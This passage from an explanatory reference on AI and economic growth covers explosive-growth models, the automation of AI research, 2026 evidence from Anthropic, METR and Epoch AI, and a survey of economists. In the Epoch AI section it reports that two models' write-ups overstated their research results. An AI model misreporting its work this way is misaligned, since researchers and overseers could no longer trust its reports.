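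Jones and Tonetti respond to such objections in their March draft with a scenario called "A.I. as a break with the past". In it, machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, which means they outpace people by 9.5 points a year instead of 3.6. The loop becomes much stronger, with $\Phi$ at about 2. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, when output per person is 2.4 times its trend. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's May slides, which call the same scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The extreme scenario that Jones wrote with Korinek and colleagues passes 13 percent ten years earlier.

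The often-quoted gain of 4 percent by 2040 is therefore at the slow end of the model's range. Jones and Tonetti regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect something in between. But the fast scenario would already have to start later, because the simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, and average US growth since then has been far lower.

The fast scenario only partly addresses the objection, because it speeds up machines without making them general. In it, firms still automate tasks one after another, starting at about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones defends a gradual transition with the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence agency DARPA's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. The example is a fair reason not to assume that firms will adopt a technology everywhere as soon as it works. But self-driving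 cars needed their own long engineering effort, and general AI might make most of that work unnecessary for later tasks.

A fast transition would require automation to proceed far faster than it has in the past. If people still do 19 percent of tasks, as ChatGPT estimated for 2023, reducing that share to 1 percent would take about 170 years at the average rate of automation since 1950, or 70 years at the computer industry's rate. To do it in 20 years, machines would have to take over about 15 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, three and a half times the computer industry's average.

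## The model of Davidson and colleagues, in which AI automates research

In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, AI does no more for research than earlier technologies did. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model what could happen if AI did much of the research itself, including the research that improves AI. They find that growth could become explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, while people still do most of the economy's work. In one of their simulations, output becomes infinite within six years. The result depends on how much progress each increase in research effort brings, and nobody has measured that well for AI.

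### When automated research leads to runaway growth

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), express the idea as an equation in which technology $A$ improves itself:

$$\dot A=A^{1+p}$$

The growth rate of $A$ is then $A^p$. If $p$ is 0.5, the growth rate doubles each time technology quadruples, and technology becomes infinite in a finite time. If $p$ is −0.5, the growth rate halves with each quadrupling. The value of $p$ is lower if ideas get harder to find and higher if machines get better at research.

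The explosion is $1/(p\,g)$ years away, where $g$ is the initial growth rate. This is the same formula as in Jones and Tonetti's model, with $p$ in place of $\Phi-1$. If growth starts at 2 percent a year, the explosion is 100 years away when $p$ is 0.5 and 500 years away when $p$ is 0.1. If growth starts at 50 percent a year, as it might for AI software, those times fall to 4 and 20 years.

Aghion and colleagues then divide research into tasks. If every task is necessary and AI takes over some of them just once, research speeds up for a while, but human researchers soon limit it again. This raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If AI instead takes over a fixed share of the remaining research tasks each year, the growth rate itself rises, because the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. For example, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks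 of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year has the same effect as adding 2 percent more researchers a year. At the returns to research that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth but does not cause a growth explosion.

An explosion is possible without complete automation if tasks are easier to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of one. The condition can then take a simple form:

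$$a+r\,b>1$$

Here $a$ is the share of production tasks that machines do, $b$ is the share of research tasks that machines do, and $r$ is the returns to research, the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. If the economy gets 1 percent more machines, output rises by $a$ percent directly. Research effort also rises by $b$ percent, which eventually improves technology, and therefore output, by $r\times b$ percent. If the two gains add up to more than 1 percent, reinvesting them increases the stock of machines by more than the original 1 percent, and each round of growth is larger than the last.

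With $r$ at one third, automating research is not enough on its own to make growth explode. If machines do all research and 40 percent of production tasks, the sum is 0.73 and growth does not explode. Raising their share of production tasks to 70 percent raises the sum to 1.03, and growth explodes. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude from the wider literature that automating research would speed up the transformation of the economy but might not cause it alone.

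The published proof for this case contains a mistake, but the result still holds. Jones has marked the mistake in the copy on his website and credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof.

### Adding software and hardware research

The model of Davidson and colleagues produces an explosion with far less automation because it adds two kinds of research with higher returns, on AI software and on computer hardware. The supply of AI workers depends on how efficient the software is, how good the chips are and how much the economy spends on chips. In the technological feedback loop, AI workers that improve software or chips increase their own number. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, which provides more money for computers and research.

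The published condition covers any number of sectors. A simplified version, in which ordinary capital keeps pace with output, is

$$f_Y+r_A f_A+r_S f_S+r_H f_H>1$$

Each $f$ is the share of people's current tasks that AI does in producing goods and services ($Y$), general research ($A$), software research ($S$) or hardware research ($H$). Each $r$ is the returns to one kind of research. The first two terms are the economic loop and the last two are the technological loop. Diminishing returns lower the values of $r$, so growth explodes only if the loops are strong enough to bring the sum above one.

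For general research, $r$ is again one third. For hardware it is about 5, because chip density has grown by about 35 percent a year and the number of researchers working on it by about 7 percent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that $r$ is 1.07 for software. The table shows the sum when AI does the same share of tasks in every sector.

| Sector | Returns to research | AI does 10% of tasks | AI does 15% of tasks |
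|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | – | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| General research | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Sum | | 0.74 | 1.11 |

Suppose the number of AI workers rises by 10 percent. When AI does 10 percent of tasks, their work eventually leads to another increase of 7.4 percent, then 5.5 percent, and the shrinking increases add up to about 38 percent. When AI does 15 percent of tasks, the next increases are 11, 12 and 14 percent, and they keep growing.

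The break-even point in the simplified version is 13.5 percent of tasks, close to the 13 percent that Davidson and colleagues calculate. In both versions, growth rises steeply before that point. In their model, long-run growth doubles when AI does 8 percent of tasks. In the simplified version, it slightly more than doubles at 8 percent and is almost eight times as fast at 12 percent.

The simplified version matches the results of Davidson and colleagues less well for hardware. It makes automating a task in hardware research five times as important as automating one in the production of goods and services, whereas their *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes it about ten times as important. Either way, the low threshold depends heavily on Moore's Law, the one well-known case where research has continued to produce such high returns.

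### The six-year simulation

In the simulation that reaches a singularity, or infinite output, within six years, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. Davidson and colleagues calibrated it to recent trends in AI: the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012.

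In this case, the sum in the simplified condition is 1.39, with 1.07 from software research and 0.32 from everything else. The software loop alone would only just sustain itself, and most of the margin comes from the small amount of automation elsewhere.

The six years are better read as the time until growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. They presumably start when AI has taken over software research, since the simulation assumes it already has. Davidson and colleagues call the simulation an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn that an economy only slightly past the threshold could take many decades to reach the same point.

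The next table shows the results of the simplified condition under other assumptions. The first column of results gives the share of tasks AI would have to do in every sector for growth to explode. The second gives the sum for the six-year case, which must exceed one for this to happen.

| Assumption | Threshold if all sectors automate equally | Sum in the six-year case |
|---|---|---|
| Values used above | 13.5% | 1.39 |
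| Returns to hardware research are half as high | 20% | 1.26 |
| Hardware research has no effect | 42% | 1.14 |
| The amount of computing power is fixed | 93% | 1.07 |
| Returns to software research are 0.45 | 15% | 0.77 |
| Returns to software research are 2.52 | 11% | 2.84 |

The values of 0.45 and 2.52 are the ends of Tadepalli's 95 percent interval. The 13 percent threshold hardly changes across that range, but in the six-year case growth does not explode if software returns are below about 0.68. A limit on computing power, by contrast, raises the threshold sevenfold but leaves the six-year case just above one.

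### Tasks that AI can't yet do

Both versions so far assume an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough AI workers can always make up for a lack of people. Davidson and colleagues say this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important. With weak links of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe, the loop weakens as it runs.

Suppose AI does 15 percent of the tasks in every sector, as in the example that gave a sum of 1.11, but the elasticity is 0.5. At first, 1 percent more AI workers might raise output by 0.15 percent. Once there are ten times as many of them, the tasks they do are so plentiful that another 1 percent raises output by only 0.017 percent. The sum falls from 1.11 to 0.13, and growth is no longer explosive.

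Davidson and colleagues show that an explosion remains possible even with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, answers this question for AI research alone, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed. In this model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The table shows results from Tadepalli's formula, with the elasticity at its estimated value of 0.61. The AI workforce is the amount of research work AI could supply relative to the human researchers' work, and the results are multiples of what people would achieve alone.

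| Research tasks AI can do | AI workforce equal to the human one | 10 times as large | 1,000 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 207 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold rise in its workforce, from 10 to 1,000 times the human one, adds little. If the workforce is small, a more capable AI adds nothing, because it has to spread the same work over more tasks. A lasting acceleration therefore requires two conditions:

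$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}>1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}>1$$

As before, $\lambda$ below one means that doubling research effort less than doubles progress, and $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When AI technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by $\eta$ percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by $\mu$ percent. The first condition concerns efficiency. Tadepalli estimates its left-hand side at 1.07, the figure used above. The second condition, which concerns capability, is harder to meet when the elasticity $\sigma$ is low, because each remaining human task then holds back research more.

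Tadepalli estimates AI's capability from how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That time has doubled every four to seven months. Combined with an assumption about how many research tasks there are of each length, this trend gives a value of 3.45 for the second condition, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. AI therefore seems to be taking over research tasks fast enough, but the chance that it is getting efficient enough is close to 50%.

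In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions hold in 49 percent of draws. An explosion occurs in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, but in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else together would remove 24 percent.

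The model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Human and AI researchers also need computing power to train models and run experiments, and if thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, a much larger AI workforce could have to wait for chips. Tadepalli leaves this limit to future work, but including it could lower the 49 percent figure considerably.

Full automation would not remove every limit either. Aghion and colleagues point out that research can slow down regardless of who does it. Human scientists need ever longer to learn what is already known, a problem AI might escape because it can absorb far more. But if the easiest discoveries have already been made, AI will also have to search among the hard ones that remain.

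Physical work could also hold back economic growth, even if machines became vastly more intelligent. Power stations, for example, have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. An intelligence explosion would cause an explosion in output only if the AI also found ways to rapidly improve physical tasks.

The last obstacle that Aghion and colleagues describe is commercial. A firm invests in a new product because it expects to profit until something better replaces it. If AI made replacements arrive almost at once, firms would have little reason to pay for any human research that innovation still required, and growth could slow or stop.

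### Why the Anthropic Institute's model finds almost no effect by 2030

Korinek co-wrote both the paper with Davidson and the Anthropic Institute's paper, but the Institute's model leaves out the technological loop because the user sets the path of AI's abilities in advance. Without that loop, by the simplified condition, AI would have to do about 75 percent of tasks for growth to explode, even if it also did general research. In the extreme scenario, AI does about 27 percent of people's former work by itself in 2030, which is about twice the 13 percent threshold that applies with the loop but far below the 75 percent needed without it. The model keeps only part of the economic loop, in which a larger economy spends more on research, and this accounts for the 0.6 percent gain in the stock of ideas.

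That part is slow. Suppose new ideas normally raise productivity by 1 percent a year, and research spending is 15 percent higher throughout the three and a half years from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. Ideas then raise productivity by an extra 0.15 percent a year, or about 0.5 percent in total.

Even if AI doubled all research outside the AI industry at the start of 2028, the same arithmetic would give a gain of only 2 percent by 2030. A large effect before then would have to come from research on AI itself, which could quickly improve systems that firms already use. Korinek and colleagues include that effect only through the gains they assume for each task, so their 0.6 percent is not evidence against a software explosion.

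### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic has published an estimate of a quantity similar to $f_S$, the share of software research that AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

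If the 26 percent counted as fully automated, it would contribute 0.28 to the simplified condition, and AI would have to do about 11 percent of the tasks in all the other sectors for growth to explode. But work that Claude leads under supervision is not fully automated, and the figure does not measure how much the other 74 percent limits research. With Tadepalli's elasticity, if only people could do the other 74 percent, even unlimited AI could raise research effort no more than 2.2-fold.

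In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do one demanding piece of AI research alone. It let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method.

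This is good evidence that at least one important research task still needed people in the autumn of 2026. But it is only one task, and a failure to match the best human idea is little evidence of how much faster people work with AI's help. Even a success could not have shown what the returns to research are, because they depend on how much harder the next method is to find.

The evidence on other sciences comes from a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. If they work 40 hours and spend all the saved time on research, their research effort rises by about a fifth. With returns of one third, that would eventually raise the level of technology by 6 or 7 percent.

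The actual gain may be smaller, because the time saved is not spread evenly across the stages of research. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Testing seems to be the bottleneck, much as review is in software. The survey measured what scientists believed about their own time and did not count discoveries.

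METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came closest to measuring the whole loop. Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff for about eleven weeks. In November, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times.

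The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, with wide uncertainty. Researchers at Anthropic mostly used AI as an assistant, so the loop seems to have strengthened somewhat well before full automation.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision by saying the details could help others go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. The acceleration is also much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are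 included.

The index could overstate or understate progress. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

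To estimate the returns to research from METR's result, economists would also need to know how much AI had increased research effort. The only direct figure comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and METR's own past research had found that people answer such questions badly.

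Without knowing how much AI raised research effort, we can't infer $\lambda$ from a doubling in the speed of progress. If AI doubled effort, $\lambda$ is 1. If it raised effort fourfold, $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the staff were right that effort rose twelvefold, $\lambda$ is 0.28. A further twelvefold increase in effort would make progress twelve times as fast if $\lambda$ is 1, but only twice as fast if it is 0.28.

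Even these calculations ignore $\beta$, because a single year is too short to separate the effect of more research from the effect of harder problems. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

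## What 69 economists forecast if AI progress is rapid

The highest growth figures come from models and reflect those models' assumptions, not what most economists expect. A survey published in March 2026, led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute, asked economists for their own forecasts. On average, the 69 economists who took part gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance. If it happens, their median forecast is that the US economy will grow by 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. That is one percentage point more than they expect overall, and far below the 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's model.

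The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. It also included 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey, so the answers may not be typical of the profession. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. Without that adjustment, the 3.5 percent forecast would be 4 percent.

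### The three scenarios

Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as people who do the work for a living and costs no more than they do. Respondents estimated the probability that a future panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
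| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Better than any freelance engineer |
| Research | Literature reviews and data analysis | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Office work | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour | Projects lasting several days, with budgets and suppliers | Running a company as well as a very good chief executive |
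| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

The slow scenario is mostly narrow AI, with agents for short jobs. The moderate scenario is agentic AI with capable robots. The rapid scenario is close to general AI, but AI surpasses people at most tasks rather than all, and people still set the overall direction.

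By late 2026, AI had probably passed the slow scenario's marker for software. In August 2025, just before the survey began, OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a professional 2 hours and 17 minutes. If that task length kept doubling every four to seven months, the trend Tadepalli used, it would have reached between 11 and 37 hours by December 2026. At the upper end, AI would complete about half of the tasks that take a working week, whereas the moderate scenario requires almost all of them. The Bun and GitHub rewrites were much larger than a week's work, but in both cases AI had a finished program to copy.

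Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, which goes beyond the literature reviews described in the slow scenario. Robots were less advanced. In May 2026, AI Frontiers wrote that they still struggled to fold laundry and wash dishes, which suggests that in most homes they could not yet do even what the slow scenario describes. For paid work in general, AI was far from the rapid scenario, since the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed about 16 percent of freelance projects to a standard clients would accept.

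### The growth forecasts

Respondents first gave an overall forecast, which accounts for everything they expect, including the chance of each scenario. They then gave conditional forecasts, which assume that a particular scenario comes true. The table shows median forecasts of yearly US GDP growth. The last column is the 80 percent interval for the late 2040s if progress is rapid, meaning that respondents saw a 10 percent chance of growth below it and a 10 percent chance above it.

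| | Average chance of rapid progress | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |

The economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, including 47 percent for the moderate scenario. But they forecast growth of only 2.8 percent in the late 2040s if progress is moderate, compared with 2.0 percent if it is slow. The average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by probability, is 2.6 percent, close to their overall forecast.

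The interval of 1.0 to 7.0 percent shows a typical economist's uncertainty and leaves out most of the disagreement between economists. When the researchers pooled all the economists' probability forecasts, the group as a whole gave a 10 percent chance of growth above 8.4 percent in the rapid scenario.

AI experts gave rapid progress almost the same probability as economists did, but expected it to raise growth more. At least a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, while three quarters of economists forecast 4.5 percent or less. Superforecasters were closer to the economists. No group's median forecast was close to the 30 percent growth in *GATE*.

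GDP growth alone understates how much the economists expect to change in the rapid scenario. They forecast that output per hour will grow by 4 percent a year in the late 2040s, about twice the recent rate. But they also expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050. The researchers attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists expect workers' share of income to drop from 55 to 45 percent and the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of the country's wealth, a level last seen in 1939.

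### What the economists disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute used a variance decomposition to separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. Suppose someone picks a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, and then a growth rate from the range that economist considers possible. The result varies between draws for four reasons, and the method calculates how much each contributes.

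| Why the growth rate varies | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 79% | 75% |
| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16% | 19% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 5% | 5% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The economists disagree far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. But about 80 percent of the variation in their forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty, not from either kind of disagreement.

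The method could have produced the opposite result, as a hypothetical example from the researchers shows. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and the other gives it 10 percent, and both expect it to raise growth by several percentage points. Disagreement about AI then contributes more than three times as much as disagreement about the economy.

Other answers give the survey's finding some support. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median chance did not consistently expect more growth from it. Their median forecast for the rapid scenario was lower than the others' for 2025–29 (3.3 percent against 3.5) but higher for 2045–49 (4.0 percent against 3.3). In a separate panel surveyed in February and early March 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the other panel, yet the overall growth forecast for 2025–29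 was still 2.5 percent. The two panels had different members, so the higher probability may not mean that economists changed their minds.

### Cunningham's opposing view

Tom Cunningham, whose list of forecasts appears at the start of this reference, had concluded the opposite: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, most economists forecast modest growth because they assume AI will not improve much, and they would forecast far more growth if they expected it to.

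The published forecasts mostly support this. According to Cunningham's notes, Goldman Sachs assumed that AI could do tasks up to level four on a seven-point difficulty scale, and left out robots. An IMF study of Europe reused Acemoglu's figures for exposure, adoption and savings, and got about 0.2 percentage points a year. A study for the European Central Bank applied the same framework to ratings by GPT-4, a model from 2023, and got about 0.3. None of these economists was estimating the effect of AI that can do most work, so their low forecasts do not show that they would expect little from it.

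The surveyed economists were told to assume AI that outperforms people at most tasks, and they still forecast 3.5 percent growth. Korinek and Suh's model gives 18 percent once AI can do every task. Some of that difference comes from assuming AI can do all tasks rather than most, but because the survey fixed what AI could do, much of it must come from disagreement about how AI affects the economy.

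The two findings can be reconciled because disagreement about timing affects growth forecasts more when AI is expected to add more to growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 5 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. If both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.15 points. If both think it would add 16 points, their forecasts differ by 2.4 points, and timing becomes a major source of disagreement. Timing mattered little in the survey because most of the economists expected even rapid progress to add only about a point. Cunningham would probably be right about people who accept the explosive growth models.

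The survey's design may also have made disagreement about AI look smaller than it is. Respondents entered their probabilities on a page that showed an earlier panel's forecast that 30 percent of experts would choose the slow scenario, 48 percent the moderate one and 22 percent the rapid one. The economists gave the moderate scenario an average probability of 47 percent. If some of them started from the earlier panel's figures, their answers would be closer together than their real views.

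The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario. If one economist is sure of slow progress and another is sure of moderate progress, the difference between their growth forecasts therefore counts as disagreement about the economy rather than about AI. Opinions about AI differ most over whether progress will be slow or moderate, and the middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17 to 60 percent. But their growth forecasts for the two scenarios are less than a percentage point apart, so separating them would probably not change the result much.

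The "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so one respondent may have imagined AI that barely meets the description, and another AI that goes far beyond it. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this but thinks the effect was small, because the respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. That suggests different readings of the scenario explain little of the disagreement between economists, but the shared departure may still have skewed the median, since economists who assumed slow robots were forecasting for a weaker AI than the one in the scenario.

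Disagreements about the forecasts may not divide neatly into those about AI and those about economics. AI Frontiers traces the range of published forecasts to three disputes: whether AI will learn tasks with no clear measure of success, whether regulation and liability will slow its use, and whether it can automate research. Only the first is mainly about AI. The second is about institutions, and the third is about both how good AI gets and how much harder new ideas are to find.

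### The reasons respondents gave

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Some added that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that energy and chips could run short.

The economists expect AI use to spread slowly, even if AI progress is rapid. In late 2024, US workers used generative AI in about 3 percent of their working hours. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 24 percent in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. Superforecasters expect only 33 percent in 2050. The measure counts hours in which people use AI, so it would miss work that AI does alone, which could be most of the work in the rapid scenario.

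Many economists also expected other trends to offset part of the gain, including an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change. Several doubted that a rich country could keep up double-digit growth, since none has done so. Many explained their TFP forecasts by pointing out that AI needs a lot of equipment, so part of its contribution would count as investment instead of higher TFP. Some compared AI to the computer boom of the late 1990s, when productivity growth rose for a few years and then fell back.

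Some respondents thought rapid progress could also reduce growth. If AI did most work, many people might leave the labour force, and some economists mentioned social unrest, war or the loss of human control over AI. A wide interval for the rapid scenario therefore includes some very bad outcomes as well as very fast growth.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked separately at the 20% of respondents with the highest overall growth forecasts for 2030. These respondents tended to expect breakthroughs in science and technology large enough to outweigh an ageing population and political trouble. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world. It is unclear, for example, whether production in outer space would count towards it.

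### Whether 3.5 percent fits the scenario

The forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year would be high by recent US standards. The United States last had a ten-year period of faster growth in 1992–2001. Growth averaged about 4 percent from 1951 to 1973, but the population was growing faster then. If the population grows by half a percent a year in the 2040s, income per person would rise by about 3 percent a year, 1.5 times its average rate over the past 150 years.

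The definition of an ability also allows for small gains. AI meets the standard as soon as it costs no more than the person it could replace, and a firm saves nothing by switching if the two cost the same. For office work, savings would probably follow soon, because the cost of AI has been falling quickly. But with robots, firms also have to pay for the machine, and the survey's definition of cost mentions only the computing.

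Over 25 years, though, the forecast gain is small for the AI abilities the scenario describes. If growth rises steadily from 3.3 to 3.5 percent, the economy in 2050 is about 40 percent larger than with slow AI progress. In Jones and Tonetti's bottleneck model, making all cognitive labour free raises GDP by 19 to 100 percent, depending on the elasticity and on whether displaced workers find other work. The economists' forecast is therefore close to what a fairly pessimistic version of that model predicts from AI doing all office work, even though the scenario also includes robots that can do every factory job. The economists may expect few firms to own such robots by 2050, or they may not have fully accepted the scenario.

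Respondents seem to have relied too much on past growth. The survey showed a chart of it beside the question, which the Forecasting Research Institute lists as a possible reason for the low forecasts. The superforecasters named historical trends as their main reason. The economists' forecast for slow AI progress also looks like an extrapolation. They expect 2.0 percent growth in the late 2040s under slow progress, while the two long-run forecasts that the researchers used for comparison are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Many respondents may have started from the historical average of 2 to 3 percent and adjusted it a little for each scenario, which is a simpler explanation than slow AI adding half a point. This method would rarely produce a forecast of 10 percent growth, however capable the AI.

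Slow adoption does not fully explain the forecasts. The period 2025–29 ends before the scenario's abilities have fully arrived, and by 2045 firms would have had about 15 years to adopt them. If delay were the main obstacle, growth should be much faster in the later period, but the economists' median forecast rises only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent.

That pattern could make sense if AI raises the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. Growth could surge in the 2030s as firms adopt AI, then settle back by 2045, as it did after the computer boom. The survey can't test this because respondents gave no growth forecasts for 2030 to 2044.

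## Testing for explosive growth in history, productivity data and interest rates

The surveyed economists relied heavily on past growth, but data can also help test whether an explosion is approaching. Models predict that productivity, income shares and interest rates should start to change years before growth explodes. The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for such signs in US data and concluded that an explosion was at least a century away. Some of the measures he used have since moved in the direction expected under the fast scenarios, but so far these changes also have ordinary explanations.

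### Nordhaus's model

Computers have become millions of billions of times faster and cheaper than the best human calculators of the nineteenth century, yet economic growth has not risen sharply. Nordhaus argues that this is because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Growth can explode only if information replaces these other inputs easily enough.

In his model, firms produce output with labour and "information capital", which improves every year. Output grows by

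$$g_Y=\alpha\,(g_A+g_K)+(1-\alpha)\,g_L$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, $g_A$ is how fast capital improves, and $g_K$ and $g_L$ are how fast the amounts of capital and labour grow. If capital improves by 10 percent a year, this adds 3.3 percentage points to growth when $\alpha$ is one third and 8 points when it is 80 percent.

Capital's share changes too, according to the standard formula

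$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\propto\left(\frac{AK}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Doubling the effective capital per worker raises capital income relative to labour income by 15 percent if $\sigma$ is 1.25, but lowers it by 16 percent if $\sigma$ is 0.8, in which case progress in computing matters less and less.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with $\sigma$ at 1.25, capital improving by 10 percent a year and a constant workforce. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but their wages are growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, because machines never become perfect substitutes for them.

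### The six tests

Nordhaus counts growth above 20 percent a year as an explosion. In the simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 percent of income. The table shows what the model predicts in the run-up to an explosion and what he found in data up to about 2015.

| Prediction | Result | Time until explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Ambiguous: close to one | – |
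| Productivity growth rises | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive: up almost half a point a year since 2000 | About 100 years |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio fell slowly | – |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Positive, but slow | Over 100 years |
| Productivity surges in industries that use information technology | Negative | – |

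The last test checks whether official statistics understate the gains from computers. If firms were getting much better computers than the statistics recorded, those firms' productivity should have risen unusually fast. Nordhaus found no broad rise of that kind.

He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods that were getting cheaper fastest. Consumers were shifting slightly away from those goods, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

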